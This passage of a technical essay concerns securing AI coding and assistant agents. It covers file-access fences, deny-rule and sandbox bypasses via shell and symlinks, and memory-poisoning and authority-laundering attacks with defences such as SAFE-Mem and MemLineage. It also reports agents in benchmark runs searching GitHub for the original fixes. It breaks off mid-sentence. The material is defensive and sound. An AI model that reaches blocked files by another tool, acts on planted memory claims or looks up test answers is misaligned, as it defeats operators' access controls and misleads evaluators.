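Rules that name a tool fail in the same way. A coding agent typically has separate tools for opening files, searching text and listing folders, plus a shell. A rule that only the file-opening tool checks has no effect on the others. The shell is the hardest to cover because it starts other programs that can open files themselves. Elastic's *The shell tool is not a silver bullet for context engineering* adds that a shell can also reach databases and the web, and recommends isolating it and logging every command. The University of Vermont warns users of Claude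 Code that its file tools and shell reach the same files under separate controls, so covering one doesn't automatically cover the other.

A company that wants the accuracy Li and colleagues got from direct reads, without the exposure, should keep the agent's tools unchanged and limit which files the agent can find.

### Four fences, weakest first

| Fence | Who enforces it | What it covers | How a failure shows |
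|---|---|---|---|
| Written instruction | Nobody, though the model usually follows it | Whatever the model applies it to | A normal, successful read that only a log reveals |
| Ignore file or deny rule | The harness | The tools that check the rule | One tool refuses and another succeeds |
| Operating-system permissions | The operating system | Every program that runs under the account | A successful read of something the account should never have had |
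| Sandbox with only the permitted files | The operating system, after someone selects the files | Every program inside the sandbox | A file that is missing, or one that somebody included by mistake |

Written instructions take little effort to write and are still worth having, because an agent told that finance files are off limits wastes fewer steps on them. But Anthropic says in its guide to Claude Code's permissions that instructions affect what the model tries to do, not what the software allows.

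### Ignore files and deny rules

An ignore file lists the names or folders an agent should not see, and a deny rule does the same in the agent's settings. In Docker's coding agent, listed files don't appear in folder listings or searches, and the file tools can't open or change them. Docker's *Ignoring files* explains that the ignore file is also hidden from the agent, since it could use a list of secrets to find them. Docker also warns that the list restricts only the file tools, so the agent can still open every listed file through the shell.

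Programmers already keep a similar list, .gitignore, which tells the version-control program git which files to leave out of a project's history. Docker's agent uses it only to hide those files from listings and searches, and the file tool can still open them. That is reasonable if the files are just clutter, but dangerous if they contain secrets. Someone who tested the list with a search would wrongly conclude that the agent couldn't read the files.

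Cursor's statements about .gitignore conflict. Its help page *Ignore files* says the editor keeps git-ignored files out of the AI's context. But in a forum thread, *Cursor does not ignore files in .gitignore*, the company replied that .gitignore applied only to indexing, not to the agent's file-reading tool. Cursor has a separate ignore file that does block that tool, though the help page says terminal commands and MCP tools may still read the files it lists.

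Claude Code uses deny rules instead of an ignore file, so a .claudeignore file has no effect. Anthropic says it makes a best effort to apply read rules across the built-in tools. The rules also apply to common shell commands that name a file, but not to programs that open files themselves. To cover those programs, a company has to turn on Claude Code's sandbox, which adds the paths in the deny rules to its own restrictions.

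The same pair of rules can have opposite effects in two products. If an administrator blocks the finance folder but allows the folder of price lists inside it, Claude Code's permission rules keep the agent out of the price lists, because a deny rule always overrides an allow rule. In Codex, the agent can read them, because a more specific rule overrides a broader one, according to OpenAI's *Permissions*. Claude Code's sandbox has separate path settings, where an allow rule can reopen part of a blocked folder. An administrator who copies a policy between products, or between layers of one product, has to test it again.

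### Confirmed failures

Vendors have confirmed several failures of these rules. In October 2025, GCVE's *CVE-2025-59829* (2025), an entry in a public catalogue of security flaws, recorded that Claude Code's deny rules did not account for symbolic links, file-system entries that point to another file. Anthropic fixed this in version 1.0.120. On 6 February 2026, MITRE's *CVE-2026-25724* (2026) recorded another failure of the same kind, which Anthropic fixed in version 2.1.7. Neither record lists any known exploitation.

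In each case, the rule protected a name and the agent reached the file under another name. Claude Code now checks both the path the agent requested, p, and the file it leads to, r(p). A permission rule applies only if it matches both, and a denial applies if it matches either:

read allowed = A(p) and A(r(p)) and not D(p) and not D(r(p))

where A means that an allow rule matches and D that a deny rule does. When the tool opens the file, it confirms that the path still leads to the place it checked.

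MITRE's *CVE-2025-64110* (2025) describes a flaw in Cursor that let a manipulated agent invalidate the existing ignore rules. Cursor fixed it in version 2.0. In a later thread, *Clarification request*, the company wrote that the agent can't modify its ignore file.

The other Cursor failure was an omission. In *cursorignore blocks file read and bash commands, but not the Grep tool*, a thread about a version from February 2026, the company confirmed that its text-search tool did not respect the ignore file, but gave no date for a fix. In a later thread about a version from late June, *cursorignore sandbox behavior seems to depend on workspace being a Git repository*, Cursor wrote that all its built-in file tools, including text search, always honour the file. A user found the text-search bug by trying each tool on the same protected file, and any company can run that test after each update.

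### What the operating system can enforce

The operating system checks every attempt to open a file against the account that the program runs under, whichever tool started the program. Account permissions are therefore much stronger than deny rules, but one account enforces only one of the three sets that the assistant has to respect. For example, if the assistant runs on Ana's laptop under her login, it can open her pay slips and saved passwords.

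A sandbox confines a program more tightly than its account does, but the sandboxes that come with coding agents may still allow wide read access, because they also have to protect the machine from damage. Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool* explains that, by default, sandboxed commands can write only to the working folder but can read almost the whole computer, including credential files. An administrator has to block access to those files separately. The sandbox covers only shell commands and the programs they start, while the built-in file tools follow the permission rules.

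Codex has permission profiles, still in beta, which are named sets of rules about what its commands may read, write or reach over the network. OpenAI presents them as a way to grant enough access for the current task. Duke University's *Introduction and Control Model* warned that, as of April 2026, Codex could read almost anything on a computer regardless of configuration. This is one university's finding about software that changes quickly, and OpenAI's documentation describes rules that should prevent such access. A company that depends on those rules should test whether its version of Codex can open a harmless file that they are supposed to block.

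Some sandboxes fail without stopping the agent. If Claude Code's sandbox can't start, Claude Code by default shows a warning and runs commands without it. Codex normally ignores a permission profile if any of its configuration files still contains the older sandbox setting. Cursor's sandbox applies the ignore file to terminal commands only if the project is a git repository, because scanning folders without that boundary could take too long. The user who reported this accepted the reason but objected to the lack of a warning, and asked Cursor to refuse to start the sandbox and explain why.

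The user is right, because a sandbox that fails to start delays somebody by an hour, while one that stops restricting access without warning may go unnoticed for months. Claude Code has a setting that prevents startup when the sandbox can't restrict access, and Ana's company should turn it on.

The administrator also has to decide who may change the limits. According to the University of Vermont, users can't override a deny rule that an administrator manages centrally, but they can widen the sandbox's read limits, because Claude Code combines the settings from every level. Anthropic offers another setting that accepts only the administrator's exceptions. Without it, users can loosen the sandbox more easily than the deny rule, even though the sandbox is technically the stronger control.

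### A view built for one task

The strongest restriction is to start with an empty sandbox and add only what the task needs. The harness builds the view for the "Calder Foods renewal" task in five steps before the agent starts.

1. **Select.** The harness asks the document store which of the task's 900 documents both Ana and the assistant may read, and gets a list of 600.
2. **Mount.** It makes those 600 files appear in the sandbox as a read-only folder. The agent gets a separate, empty folder for its drafts, so it can't alter a price list by mistake.
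3. **Remove credentials.** It starts the sandbox without passwords, access keys or login tokens.
4. **Leave out histories and backups.** It takes the current version of each file and nothing else.
5. **Close the network.** The agent's search requests go through the harness, which applies the same limits.

The harness has to select individual files, because files in the same folder can have different permissions. Calder's folder also holds the margin forecast, and mounting the folder would give the agent access to some of the 300 documents that the first step excluded, along with any file a colleague saves there later. Selecting individual files also hides the names of the excluded ones, which would reveal that a forecast exists.

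Credentials need a separate step because one small key file can give access to a large store. If the assistant's own login were in the sandbox and the network were open, the agent could fetch any of the 700,000 documents without using the mounted folder. Keys can also be in environment variables, which are named settings that often contain credentials, and Anthropic notes that sandboxed commands inherit these from the program that starts them. Anthropic also advises that a sandbox limit both file and network access, since a gap in one can make the other ineffective.

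The harness can mount the store's live files or make copies. With copies, the agent works from one consistent set of prices, but if Ana loses access at noon, the agent still has the copies. Live files show changes in content, but they reflect changes in permission only if the store checks each read. For a discount question that takes ten minutes, copies seem good enough, provided the harness deletes the sandbox at the end. For a task that runs for a week, the harness needs to check permissions again each day.

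### Why histories have to go

Earlier versions of a document may contain information that people allowed to read the current version should not see. Suppose someone in finance drafted the Calder price list with a column of costs, deleted the column and shared the file with sales. Ana is allowed to read the price list, but she could work out the margin from its first version.

Coding benchmarks had this problem on a large scale. SWE-bench gives an agent a real bug report from an open-source project and the project's code from before the repair, then tests the agent's fix. Git stores a project as a series of saved versions, called commits. *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking*, by the coding-model developer Poolside, explains that unless the benchmark's builders clean the copied project, it also contains every commit up to the day it was copied. These commits often include the real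 repair, which an agent could look up. Poolside found the same weakness in a related benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro.

One of SWE-bench's maintainers described the leak as a classic bug. The team already had code to remove the later history but had mistakenly believed it was sufficient, and they then patched it. The agents could read the later commits because they came with the folder, although no rule had forbidden this and nobody had decided to allow it.

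Others who run these benchmarks have since tried two remedies. Cursor replaces the whole history with a single commit before the agent starts and blocks nearly all network access, then restores the history for scoring. Superconductor keeps the commits up to the starting point and removes later ones. It made the change after finding 12 runs, by two models, in which agents searched GitHub for the original fix. Its approach is closer to real work, where engineers read old commits to learn why the code was written that way. Cursor says its restrictions suit tests built from public projects, but it prefers private test material, which lets agents use their tools normally.

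As the maintainers' failed cleanup shows, removing forbidden material from a full copy requires somebody to think of every place it might be, including old versions, comments, recycle bins, automatic saves and last month's backup. Ana's company can avoid that search by starting with an empty view and adding documents to it. If an earlier contract matters to the renewal, the sales department can check who may read it, then add that one version to the task as a separate document.

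### When the agent asks for more

Even a careful selection will miss something, such as the June email filed under Calder's old name, so the agent needs a way to request more material.

According to OpenAI, Codex already has a mode in which the agent works inside the sandbox and asks when it needs to go beyond it. By default the user decides, but the company can pass eligible requests to a reviewer agent. In Claude Code, a command that fails because of the sandbox may run again outside it if the user approves. These arrangements suit a programmer on her own machine, but permission to run a command without the sandbox would be far too broad for Ana, who only wants to add one email.

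A narrower procedure would start with the agent describing what it lacks, for instance "correspondence about Calder's discount tier". The harness searches the 18,000 documents that both Ana and the assistant may read, and shows her the titles it finds. She picks the email, and the harness mounts that file read-only until the task ends and logs the addition. If the only match is the margin forecast, the harness reports that it found nothing. Ana can ask the head of finance for access, but she does so outside the session and without the agent.

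Frequent requests bring a different risk, prompt fatigue, in which people stop reading the prompts and approve everything. Lecture slides from UT Austin trace it to the choice of which actions need approval. One request per renewal is tolerable, but thirty would train Ana to click "yes". A reviewer model could handle most of them. Models judge permissions unreliably, but the worst mistake possible here is adding a document that Ana and the assistant are already allowed to read. Such a document can still do harm if a malicious email prompted the request, so Ana should see the list of additions before the assistant sends anything outside the company.

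### What a narrow view costs

The agent can only ask for missing evidence if it notices that something is missing, and it won't notice if it has an old email that gives Calder's tier as B. Li and colleagues argue against search engines on the grounds that better reasoning later can't recover evidence that an early filter removed. A per-task view is also an early filter, and it is stricter than a search engine because the agent can't get around it by rephrasing the query.

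This is a serious objection to narrow tasks, but a weak one to the other two limits. Ana's permissions and the assistant's are meant to exclude some useful evidence, such as the margin forecast. The task limit is partly a guess about relevance, which the company can test. It could run 100 past renewal questions with the 600 files and again with all 18,000, then have someone read the pairs of answers that disagree. Both runs stay within Ana's rights, so the test shows her nothing she isn't allowed to see. Because an agent's answers also vary from one run to the next, each question needs several runs with each set of files before a difference means much.

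If the test shows that the missing documents are mostly emails under former customer names, the sales department can add those names to the task. If the missing documents follow no pattern, the task is probably too narrow. The company could then drop the task limit for ordinary questions and keep it for sessions that read emails from outside the company, where a hidden instruction is most likely to arrive.

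## Limit what a stored memory may be used for

When the Calder renewal ends, the harness deletes the sandbox, but the notes the agent saved during the task remain. Even if Ana is allowed to read them all, a note can do harm if the agent later relies on it for something its source could not justify. Each note therefore needs a record of what it may be used for, in addition to an ACL.

Suppose Ben asks the assistant to summarise a trade website's review of packaging suppliers. The review calls Northway Packaging "an approved supplier", meaning that a trade association has approved it. The assistant saves a note: "Northway Packaging is an approved supplier." Three weeks later, Ben asks which packaging supplier the company should use, and the assistant recommends Northway in the mistaken belief that he has already approved it. The website is a good source for what the review said but not for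 what Ben decided, and the note doesn't show whether it came from the website or from Ben.

This is authority laundering, where the agent gives a stored claim more authority than its source had. The note was accurate in its original sense and Ben was allowed to read it, so neither a fact check nor a permission check would have caught the mistake.

### No attacker required

In *When Memory Becomes Authority*, Zhan, Guo and colleagues (2026) measured how often claims gain authority when a model turns a conversation into notes. They built 350 pairs of conversations. In one conversation of each pair, the user states a claim, and in the other the same claim comes only from a source that can't speak for the user, such as an outside report or the assistant's own suggestion. They tested seven note-writing methods, most adapted from widely used memory products, each with seven models. In 48 of the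 49 combinations, at least some claims had more authority in the notes than in the conversation. The exception had saved none of the claims in question.

On average, the models left out 74.0% of the claims that lacked the user's authority, saved 8.2% with their source intact and gave 17.8% too much authority. So when a note did keep such a claim, it overstated the claim's authority about two-thirds of the time. Zhan and colleagues then gave notes without sources to seven models and asked them to act. The models took the forbidden action in 50.3% of cases and the matching legitimate action in 49.4%, which means that they couldn't tell the two apart. (Zhan and colleagues call the general failure "authority collapse" and keep "laundering" for its deliberate use.)

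Permissions that change over time cause similar trouble. *Agent Memory Is a Surface for Endogenous Authorization Laundering* (Cerruti, Okamoto and Erol, 2026) describes a buyer who may order lunches and coffee from a caterer for up to $6,000. An approver later narrows this to lunches. Then a routine record in the purchasing software lists the caterer under "lunches and reception refreshments". The record has no authority to change the permission, but the model that maintains the memory adds refreshments to the stored permission, and a second model places a $6,000 order for them.

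Across purchasing, cybersecurity and finance, the stored memory wrongly permitted up to 45.4% of the requests that the true record forbade. When the memory wrongly permitted a request, the acting model went ahead with it in 99.0% of trials. When the researchers replaced only the faulty memory with a correct one, the model went ahead in 1 of 390 trials. A more careful acting model therefore offers little protection, because it is correctly following the record it has. In some cases the memory model had treated a casual restatement as a new permission. In others it had failed to save a withdrawal, so the old permission stayed in force.

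Both studies used invented cases, and Cerruti and colleagues had a model help write theirs, so the rates may be very different in a real company. The studies still show that ordinary note-keeping can produce false permissions without any malicious text.

An attacker can exploit the same weakness through memory poisoning, which means planting text that the agent will store and act on in a later session. The text may sit in a web page, an email or a document, and it can be a simple claim, such as "Your team has approved Northway", rather than an instruction. The attacker can also scatter harmless-looking fragments and wait for the agent to combine them in a summary. Summarising may make the planted claim more persuasive too. In tests reported in *Manufactured Confidence* (2026), two memory products always rewrote a tentative claim that someone was an administrator as a confident statement,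 while a store that kept the original wording never did.

### Inspecting the text of a note

Some defences look for suspicious content. A-MemGuard compares the retrieved notes with one another and treats as suspect any that don't fit. DRIFT looks for injected instructions and isolates them, and other tools use a classifier or use a model to clean the text. The Northway note would probably pass all of these checks, since it contains no instruction and contradicts nothing.

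*SAFE-Mem* (Li, Kang and colleagues, 2026) compared several defences on MPBench, a benchmark of memory-poisoning attacks. With GPT-5.6-terra and no defence, 26.7% of attacks succeeded. DRIFT reduced this only slightly, to 25.1%, while A-MemGuard reduced it to 13.1%. But A-MemGuard also blocked too much. On LoCoMo, the attack-free benchmark of long conversations that Fu and colleagues used for SoMem, it lowered accuracy from 50.2% to 38.1%.

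Comparing notes can fail if an attacker plants enough paraphrases of a false claim to make it the majority view. Li and colleagues report that, with GPT-4o-mini, A-MemGuard let through 36.0% of attacks that used three copies and 68.1% of those that used five. But these were different attacks, and with no defence they succeeded 45.1% and 76.5% of the time, so A-MemGuard lowered the success rate by about nine percentage points in the first group and eight in the second. With GPT-5.6-terra, it was more effective against five copies than against three. The attack makes sense in theory, but these figures are poor evidence that adding copies makes A-MemGuard less effective.

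### Tracing a note to its source

Provenance defences judge a note by where it came from, not by its wording. *Memlineage* (Ouyang and Hou, 2026) describes one that begins with signatures. Each writer, whether Ben, the agent or a tool, has a cryptographic key, and the software signs every memory entry with its writer's key. It checks the signature each time it retrieves an entry and drops any entry that fails. It also keeps a fingerprint of every entry in a log that nobody can rewrite, and deleting an entry adds a marker to the log instead of removing the old line.

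A signature proves who wrote the Northway note but not where its contents came from. The agent really did write it, so the signature is valid. MemLineage therefore also records which entries were in the context window when the agent wrote the note, and gives each of these parents a weight between 0 and 1 for how much it influenced the result. Trust ratings run from 0 (trusted) to 3 (external), and a new entry c takes the worst rating among its influential parents:

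trust(c) = max trust(p), over parents p with w(p, c) > τ

where w(p, c) is the weight and τ a threshold that the company sets. The review is external and strongly influenced the note, so the note counts as untrusted too.

The threshold matters more when notes are derived from other notes. Suppose the agent summarises the note, then repeatedly summarises the latest summary, and the estimated influence falls by 30% at each step, from 0.90 to 0.63, 0.44, 0.31 and 0.22. With τ at 0.30, the fifth link falls below the threshold. MemLineage treats an entry without influential parents as trusted, so the review's claim now counts as trusted and is no longer traced to the review. Ouyang and Hou calculate that chains of five need a threshold of 0.10 or less. Giving full weight to everything in the window would avoid the problem, but it would also mark many harmless notes as untrusted.

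When the agent proposes a sensitive action, such as a payment, a gate checks the ratings of the notes the action is based on. The gate can block the action, prompt the user, remove the untrusted notes and let the agent try again, or replace a doubtful value with one from an authorised source. For example, it could take the payee from a trusted bill instead of from a to-do item that arrived by email.

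In Ouyang and Hou's scripted tests, which used no live model, signatures alone stopped one of three kinds of attack and MemLineage stopped all three. These tests mostly confirm that the software follows its own rules. They also ran six banking attacks on a live model in a deliberately vulnerable set-up. All six succeeded with signatures alone, and none succeeded with MemLineage. The result is encouraging, but the sample is very small.

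On MPBench, MemLineage lowered the attack success rate with GPT-5.6-terra only from 26.7% to 24.6%. MemLineage controls actions, but MPBench also counts an attack as successful if the answer endorses the planted claim. At Ana's company, MemLineage could stop the assistant from acting on the note and paying Northway, but the assistant could still tell Ben that he had approved the firm.

TMA-NM, by Yedidel Louck, is much stricter. *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* (2026) summarises his argument that an agent's own summaries can hide a claim's untrusted source, and that no defence based on content or lineage can reliably detect this afterwards. He concludes that the software has to set the claim's origin when it writes the claim to memory. In the strict form that Li and colleagues tested, TMA-NM withholds every note derived from outside material. It let through 2.7% of attacks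 on GPT-5.6-terra, but the assistant could recall only 9.6% of the things users had explicitly asked it to remember, because most of those requests arrived with a document or web page. A milder form, which protects only security-relevant values, let through 39.4% of attacks on GPT-4o-mini.

Cerruti and colleagues found a similar trade-off when they kept a stored permission only if every source it cited was entitled to grant one. Unauthorised actions fell from 23.5% to 7.3%, but legitimate actions also fell, from 93.1% to 53.2%. The filter deleted valid permissions because their records also cited a colleague who was not entitled to grant them.

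MemLineage would let Ben's assistant repeat the false approval, and strict TMA-NM would stop it from telling him what the review contained. A company can avoid both problems only if the decision depends on what Ben is asking for.

### SAFE-Mem's three labels

SAFE-Mem splits what the agent reads into claims and gives each claim a kind, an authority and a scope.

The kind describes how much the claim would bind the agent if the agent adopted it. There are five, in increasing order:

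| Level | Kind | What it would govern |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Description | Nothing; it reports what a source stated |
| 2 | Attribute | Answers about a person or thing |
| 3 | Preference | Choices the agent makes for someone |
| 4 | Rule | Every future occasion that fits its condition |
| 5 | Permission | What the agent may do, or whom it may trust |

Authority is the strongest kind that the claim's source can establish, and it depends on the channel through which the sentence arrived. A sentence in Ben's own message can establish anything up to a permission, and one from another participant in a conversation can establish an attribute. Web pages, emails, documents and tool outputs can establish only a description, even if they contain a line attributed to Ben.

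Scope limits whom the authority covers. Ben's statements can set rules for Ben but not for Ana.

A model assigns the kind and may get it wrong, so the system uses the claim only at its effective level

λ(c) = min(κ(c), α(c))

where κ(c) is the kind and α(c) the authority. If the model extracts a claim while looking at several inputs, the claim gets the lowest authority among them. The same applies to the agent's own answers, so an answer based on a web page goes back into memory as a description. This matters because agents readily take their own records for permission. When Cerruti and colleagues fed an agent's action log back into its memory, the memory model created 171 permissions that cited nothing except the agent's own log lines, compared with 4 when the added lines had no content.

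Only an explicit request from the user can raise a claim's authority. If Ben writes "keep the payment settings in this document", the system raises the authority of the claims he refers to, but no higher than the kind he asked for. The model that looks for such requests sees only Ben's sentences, not the document, so a line in the document that reads "remember this" has no effect.

### The Northway note under SAFE-Mem

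Say that Ben's original message was "Remember that we only use suppliers with 60-day payment terms. Also, summarise this review." In another session, he mentions that Ana likes Northway. When he later asks a question q, a model reads the question and nothing else, and decides what kind of claim the answer needs, u(q), and whom the question concerns, t(q). SAFE-Mem admits a claim c if

λ(c) ≥ u(q) and (u(q) = description or t(q) ∈ s(c))

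where s(c) is the claim's scope. Anything in memory may therefore help to report what a source stated, but a stronger use needs a high enough level and authority over the right person.

| Stored claim | Kind | Authority | Effective level | "What did the review say about Northway?" (description) | "Which supplier should we use?" (preference) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Northway is an approved supplier (from the review) | 5 | 1 | 1 | Admitted | Withheld |
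| We only use suppliers with 60-day terms (from Ben's request) | 4 | 4 | 4 | Admitted | Admitted |
| Ana likes Northway (from Ben) | 1 | 5 | 1 | Admitted | Withheld |

The assistant can now tell Ben that the review described Northway as approved. When he asks for a recommendation, it receives his rule on payment terms but not the approval. The remark about Ana shows why SAFE-Mem needs both labels. Ben has full authority over his own affairs, but a report of someone else's taste is not a preference of his.

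SAFE-Mem filters out inadmissible claims before it ranks the rest. It then retrieves the four claims closest to the question, plus up to four short passages in the original words of the user or another participant. If it ranked first, a dozen planted notes about Northway could take all four places and push out Ben's rule, just as forbidden documents push out permitted ones when a company filters search results too late. When retrieved claims contradict each other, the one with the highest authority stands. If their authority is equal, the assistant reports the disagreement.

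The check runs again when the agent calls a tool. Suppose the review includes a bank account for deposits, and Ben asks the assistant to summarise the review and pay the deposit. If the system judges that this request needs only a description, the account number enters the context window. Before the payment goes out, the software checks the tool call for identifiers that Ben didn't type himself. It refuses the call if any of them appears only in entries below the attribute level or the level the request needs, whichever is higher. Ben can still pay by entering the account number himself.

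Taking the lower of two levels comes from information-flow control, a branch of computer security in which data carries labels and anything computed from the data inherits them. ADEPT, the early system that labelled its programs' output, used labels for secrecy. SAFE-Mem uses them for integrity, so that a result is never more trustworthy than its least trustworthy source. FIDES and CaMeL apply information-flow control to agents by keeping untrusted data from steering the agent's plan. Li and colleagues write that these systems treat memory as trusted or leave it out of scope, and Ouyang and Hou add that FIDES doesn't preserve its labels when a model turns labelled text into a new note. SAFE-Mem addresses that gap but, unlike FIDES, doesn't track secrecy. A company could reasonably use flow control within a session and stored labels between sessions.

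### Results on four models

MPBench pairs users' requests with web pages, emails, documents and tool outputs. Li and colleagues loaded all 6,240 cases into one user's memory and scored whether later answers relied on a planted claim (2,999 attacks), whether the assistant could recall what users had asked it to keep (249 cases), and whether it avoided asserting things about the user that a document had only suggested (2,607 cases), which they call restraint. They also asked 1,540 questions about ten long conversations from LoCoMo. The table gives percentages. Higher is better for every measure except attack success.

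| Measure | Defence | GPT-5.6-terra | GPT-4o-mini | Claude Haiku 5.5 | Qwen3.8-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success | None | 26.7 | 49.8 | 10.9 | 41.1 |
| | TMA-NM | 2.7 | 2.4 | 0.5 | 1.4 |
| | SAFE-Mem | 2.6 | 6.2 | 1.5 | 1.9 |
| Requested memories recalled | None | 75.9 | 79.5 | 71.5 | 78.3 |
| | TMA-NM | 9.6 | 9.6 | 2.4 | 2.0 |
| | SAFE-Mem | 86.3 | 85.9 | 84.3 | 83.1 |
| Restraint | None | 35.1 | 36.5 | 45.8 | 35.5 |
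| | TMA-NM | 94.7 | 94.7 | 98.4 | 98.7 |
| | SAFE-Mem | 48.4 | 50.6 | 51.4 | 49.2 |
| LoCoMo accuracy | None | 50.2 | 39.5 | 50.4 | 44.2 |
| | TMA-NM | 50.2 | 39.5 | 50.4 | 44.1 |
| | SAFE-Mem | 61.3 | 54.6 | 53.5 | 47.0 |

SAFE-Mem blocked nearly as many attacks as TMA-NM and kept far more of what users wanted. It did so by limiting retrieval rather than by keeping planted claims out of memory. With GPT-5.6-terra, it stored the planted claim in 38.0% of attacks but retrieved it for the attacker's target question in only 1.1%. The admission test was responsible for this protection, since the same memory let through 62.3% of attacks on GPT-4o-mini when the test was off.

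The higher LoCoMo scores come from SAFE-Mem's memory, which keeps more of the original wording than the simple memory that the other defences shared. Without its access rules, SAFE-Mem scored higher still, at 64.9% on GPT-5.6-terra and 58.4% on GPT-4o-mini. The rules therefore lowered accuracy by almost four points, but the better memory more than made up for that loss. On LongMemEval, overall accuracy with GPT-4o-mini rose from 45.2% to 58.2%, but accuracy on 30 questions about users' preferences fell from 33.3% to 16.7%.

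SAFE-Mem's clearest weakness is that it often treats opinions a user has only read as the user's own. If Ben reads an article that praises 60-day payment terms and never comments on it, the assistant may later tell him that he prefers them. SAFE-Mem's restraint, the share of cases in which it avoided this kind of mistake, was only about 50%. It did better than no defence on every model, but on Claude Haiku 5.5 both A-MemGuard (64.0%) and MemLineage (56.5%) did better. Retrieving fewer original passages helps a little. With GPT-4o-mini, restraint was 54.8% with two passages and 45.8% with eight. For most companies, wrongly attributed opinions are probably a more common problem than poisoning, because the problem arises whenever someone reads a document that they don't agree with.

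GPT-4o-mini scored the MPBench answers. The researchers labelled 200 attack answers themselves without seeing its verdicts, and agreed with it on 83.5%. In 27 of the 33 disagreements, GPT-4o-mini had counted an attack as successful and the human had not, so the true success rates may be lower than those in the table. With this much judging error, the gap of a few points between SAFE-Mem and TMA-NM is weak evidence of a real difference. The gap in recalled memories is much too large for judging errors to explain.

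The model that decides what a question needs can also be wrong. GPT-5.6-terra agreed with the researchers' labels 94.0% of the time on whether a question needed only a description or something stronger, and GPT-4o-mini agreed 85.3% of the time. If Ben asks for a recommendation and the model classifies it as a request for a summary, the approval gets through.

The researchers also tested attackers who knew the design, rewriting every attack with a forged signature from the account owner, a forged request to remember, or other tricks aimed at particular parts of the system. One rewrite raised the success rate against an undefended Claude Haiku 5.5 from 10.9% to 30.9%, but no rewrite added more than 1.4 points against SAFE-Mem. An attacker who controls only the text of a web page can't change the record of how that text arrived.

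That protection works only if the harness's channel records are correct. If Ben pastes the review into the chat box and the harness records the whole message as his own words, every line of the review can establish a permission. A company that adopts this design should test pasted text, forwarded emails and dictated messages before anything else. Ben can also undo the protection himself by agreeing when the assistant offers to remember the review's recommendation. SAFE-Mem also doesn't check facts, so a false description remains available as a description.

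The check at tool calls prevented harm in another test, where an attacker who shared an agent's memory planted reasoning that led the agent to open the wrong patient's records. With SAFE-Mem, the agent still drafted code for the wrong patient on 72.4% of the victim's questions, slightly more often than with no defence, but the check stopped all of those drafts from running. When the researchers removed scope, 44.4% of the attacks ran. Giving each user a separate memory also stopped every attack, but it removed 71.4% of the memories that harmless questions would have retrieved, compared with 2.0% for SAFE-Mem. These labels don't determine whether the users should have been able to read one another's entries, which is a question of confidentiality.

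### Warning labels

A much easier option is to add a warning to stored text and let the model decide how to treat it. Argha, who works for the AI company Arcade.dev, reports in *Trustworthy Context Is Untrusted By Default* that a preamble warning that another agent had written the stored text and that it might be out of date reduced one class of contamination from 88.8% to 33.3%. The figures come from a talk abstract that doesn't specify the models or sample size. AAIF, the Agentic AI Foundation, calls the result "a large improvement and a terrible security boundary", which seems right because much of the contamination remained even if the figures are accurate.

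Other tests suggest that general warnings make a model act less often without helping it distinguish forbidden actions from legitimate ones. When Zhan and colleagues warned models that a memory might be distorted or unreliable, forbidden actions fell from 50.3% to 26.2%, but legitimate actions fell almost as much, from 49.4% to 26.1%. In *Manufactured Confidence*, an "unverified" tag lowered one model's rate of unauthorised grants only from 0.72 to 0.52. The models in that study responded to how confidently a claim was worded, not to its stated source.

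Specific labels work much better. When Zhan and colleagues labeled each memory with its correct authority and a description of its source, forbidden actions fell to 2.7% while legitimate ones stayed at 53.9%. A model can also assign these labels. In a complete system with automatic labels, forbidden actions fell from 16.9% to zero, and the share of legitimate tasks completed stayed at about 40%. But the results depend on which model reads the labels. GPT-5.4 mini still took 13.4% of forbidden actions when the labels were correct.

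Withholding a claim avoids that dependence. When SAFE-Mem showed inadmissible claims with a "description" label instead of leaving them out, attack success rose from 2.6% to 6.2% on GPT-5.6-terra and from 6.2% to 19.6% on GPT-4o-mini. LoCoMo accuracy also rose by about three points, so labels may be worth the risk when the assistant only answers questions about past conversations, but they are a bad choice when it can place orders.

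### Who may edit the memory

In many products, the agent that reads the notes also writes them, and there are good reasons for this. Nobody at Ana's company has time to maintain notes on every customer, and a memory that no one updates also becomes inaccurate, like the old note that puts Calder in tier B. Fu and colleagues found that topic documents written by the agent improved its answers. Cerruti and colleagues' results are another reason not to simply freeze the memory, because one of the two causes of false permissions was failing to record that a permission had been withdrawn.

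The argument against letting an agent edit its own permissions is that it can in effect grant itself new ones, even unintentionally, for instance by saving a note among the files that Letta's MemFS always loads. Small errors also persist. Cerruti and colleagues compared memories that a model wrote once, from the full history, with memories that it revised after each batch of messages without seeing earlier messages. When the memory consisted of structured records, unauthorised actions averaged 0.8% with the single write and 27.7% with the revisions. When asked to review its own work, the model repaired only about 2% of the errors.

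Telling the model to record only permissions from an authorised approver reduced unauthorised actions from 45.9% to 11.8% in finance but increased them from 10.5% to 20.4% in cybersecurity. In cybersecurity, the instruction led the model to produce more malformed updates, so real changes went unrecorded. Rebuilding the memory from the original messages at regular intervals worked better. It cut the average rate of unauthorised actions from 27.7% to 4.3% without blocking more legitimate actions, though it used up to three times as much input text. Rebuilding also requires originals that the agent can't alter, and later updates can bring the errors back. In one purchasing test, the rate of unauthorised actions was 2.5% when the rebuild came after the misleading messages, but 48.1% when two more updates followed the rebuild.

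The objections apply mainly to permissions and rules, and the benefits mainly to facts and summaries, so the company can treat the two groups differently. The agent may write, correct and reorganise descriptions of what it has read. Ordinary code sets each claim's authority from the channel records, and the agent can't change that authority. Only a person with the right to grant a rule or permission can create it. Ben, for example, can set preferences for himself, but he can't approve a supplier for the whole company by asking an assistant to remember that the supplier is approved.

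Some decisions shouldn't be stored in agent memory. If the purchasing department keeps a register of approved suppliers, the harness can require the assistant to check it before placing an order. The assistant can use a note about Northway as a reminder to look the supplier up in the register, but not as proof that Northway is approved.

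## Limit who can read shared memory

In a private conversation on Monday, Ben tells the assistant that finance may withdraw Calder Foods' credit terms because Calder has paid late three times. The assistant saves this in a note. On Wednesday, Ben discusses the renewal in a group chat with Ana and Cara, a contracts lawyer, and asks the assistant what to propose. It suggests payment in advance, "given that finance may withdraw Calder's credit". Ana and Cara have now read what Ben told the assistant in confidence.

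The checks described so far would have let this through. Ben's remark never appeared in a document, so it had no ACL. Authority labels wouldn't have helped, because the note accurately records what Ben said. The assistant was acting for Ben, who may read his own notes, and the harness checked only his access even though three people read the answer.

### Give every note an audience

The design in *Audience-Bound Persistent Memory* keeps one shared memory and labels each note with an audience, the people who may see it. When the harness saves a note from a conversation, it sets the audience to everyone the messaging service lists as present. The note's wording doesn't affect the audience, so a planted line such as "share this with everyone" can't widen it.

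Before each call to the model, the harness works out who will see the answer. It admits a note m only if

V ⊆ Aud(m)

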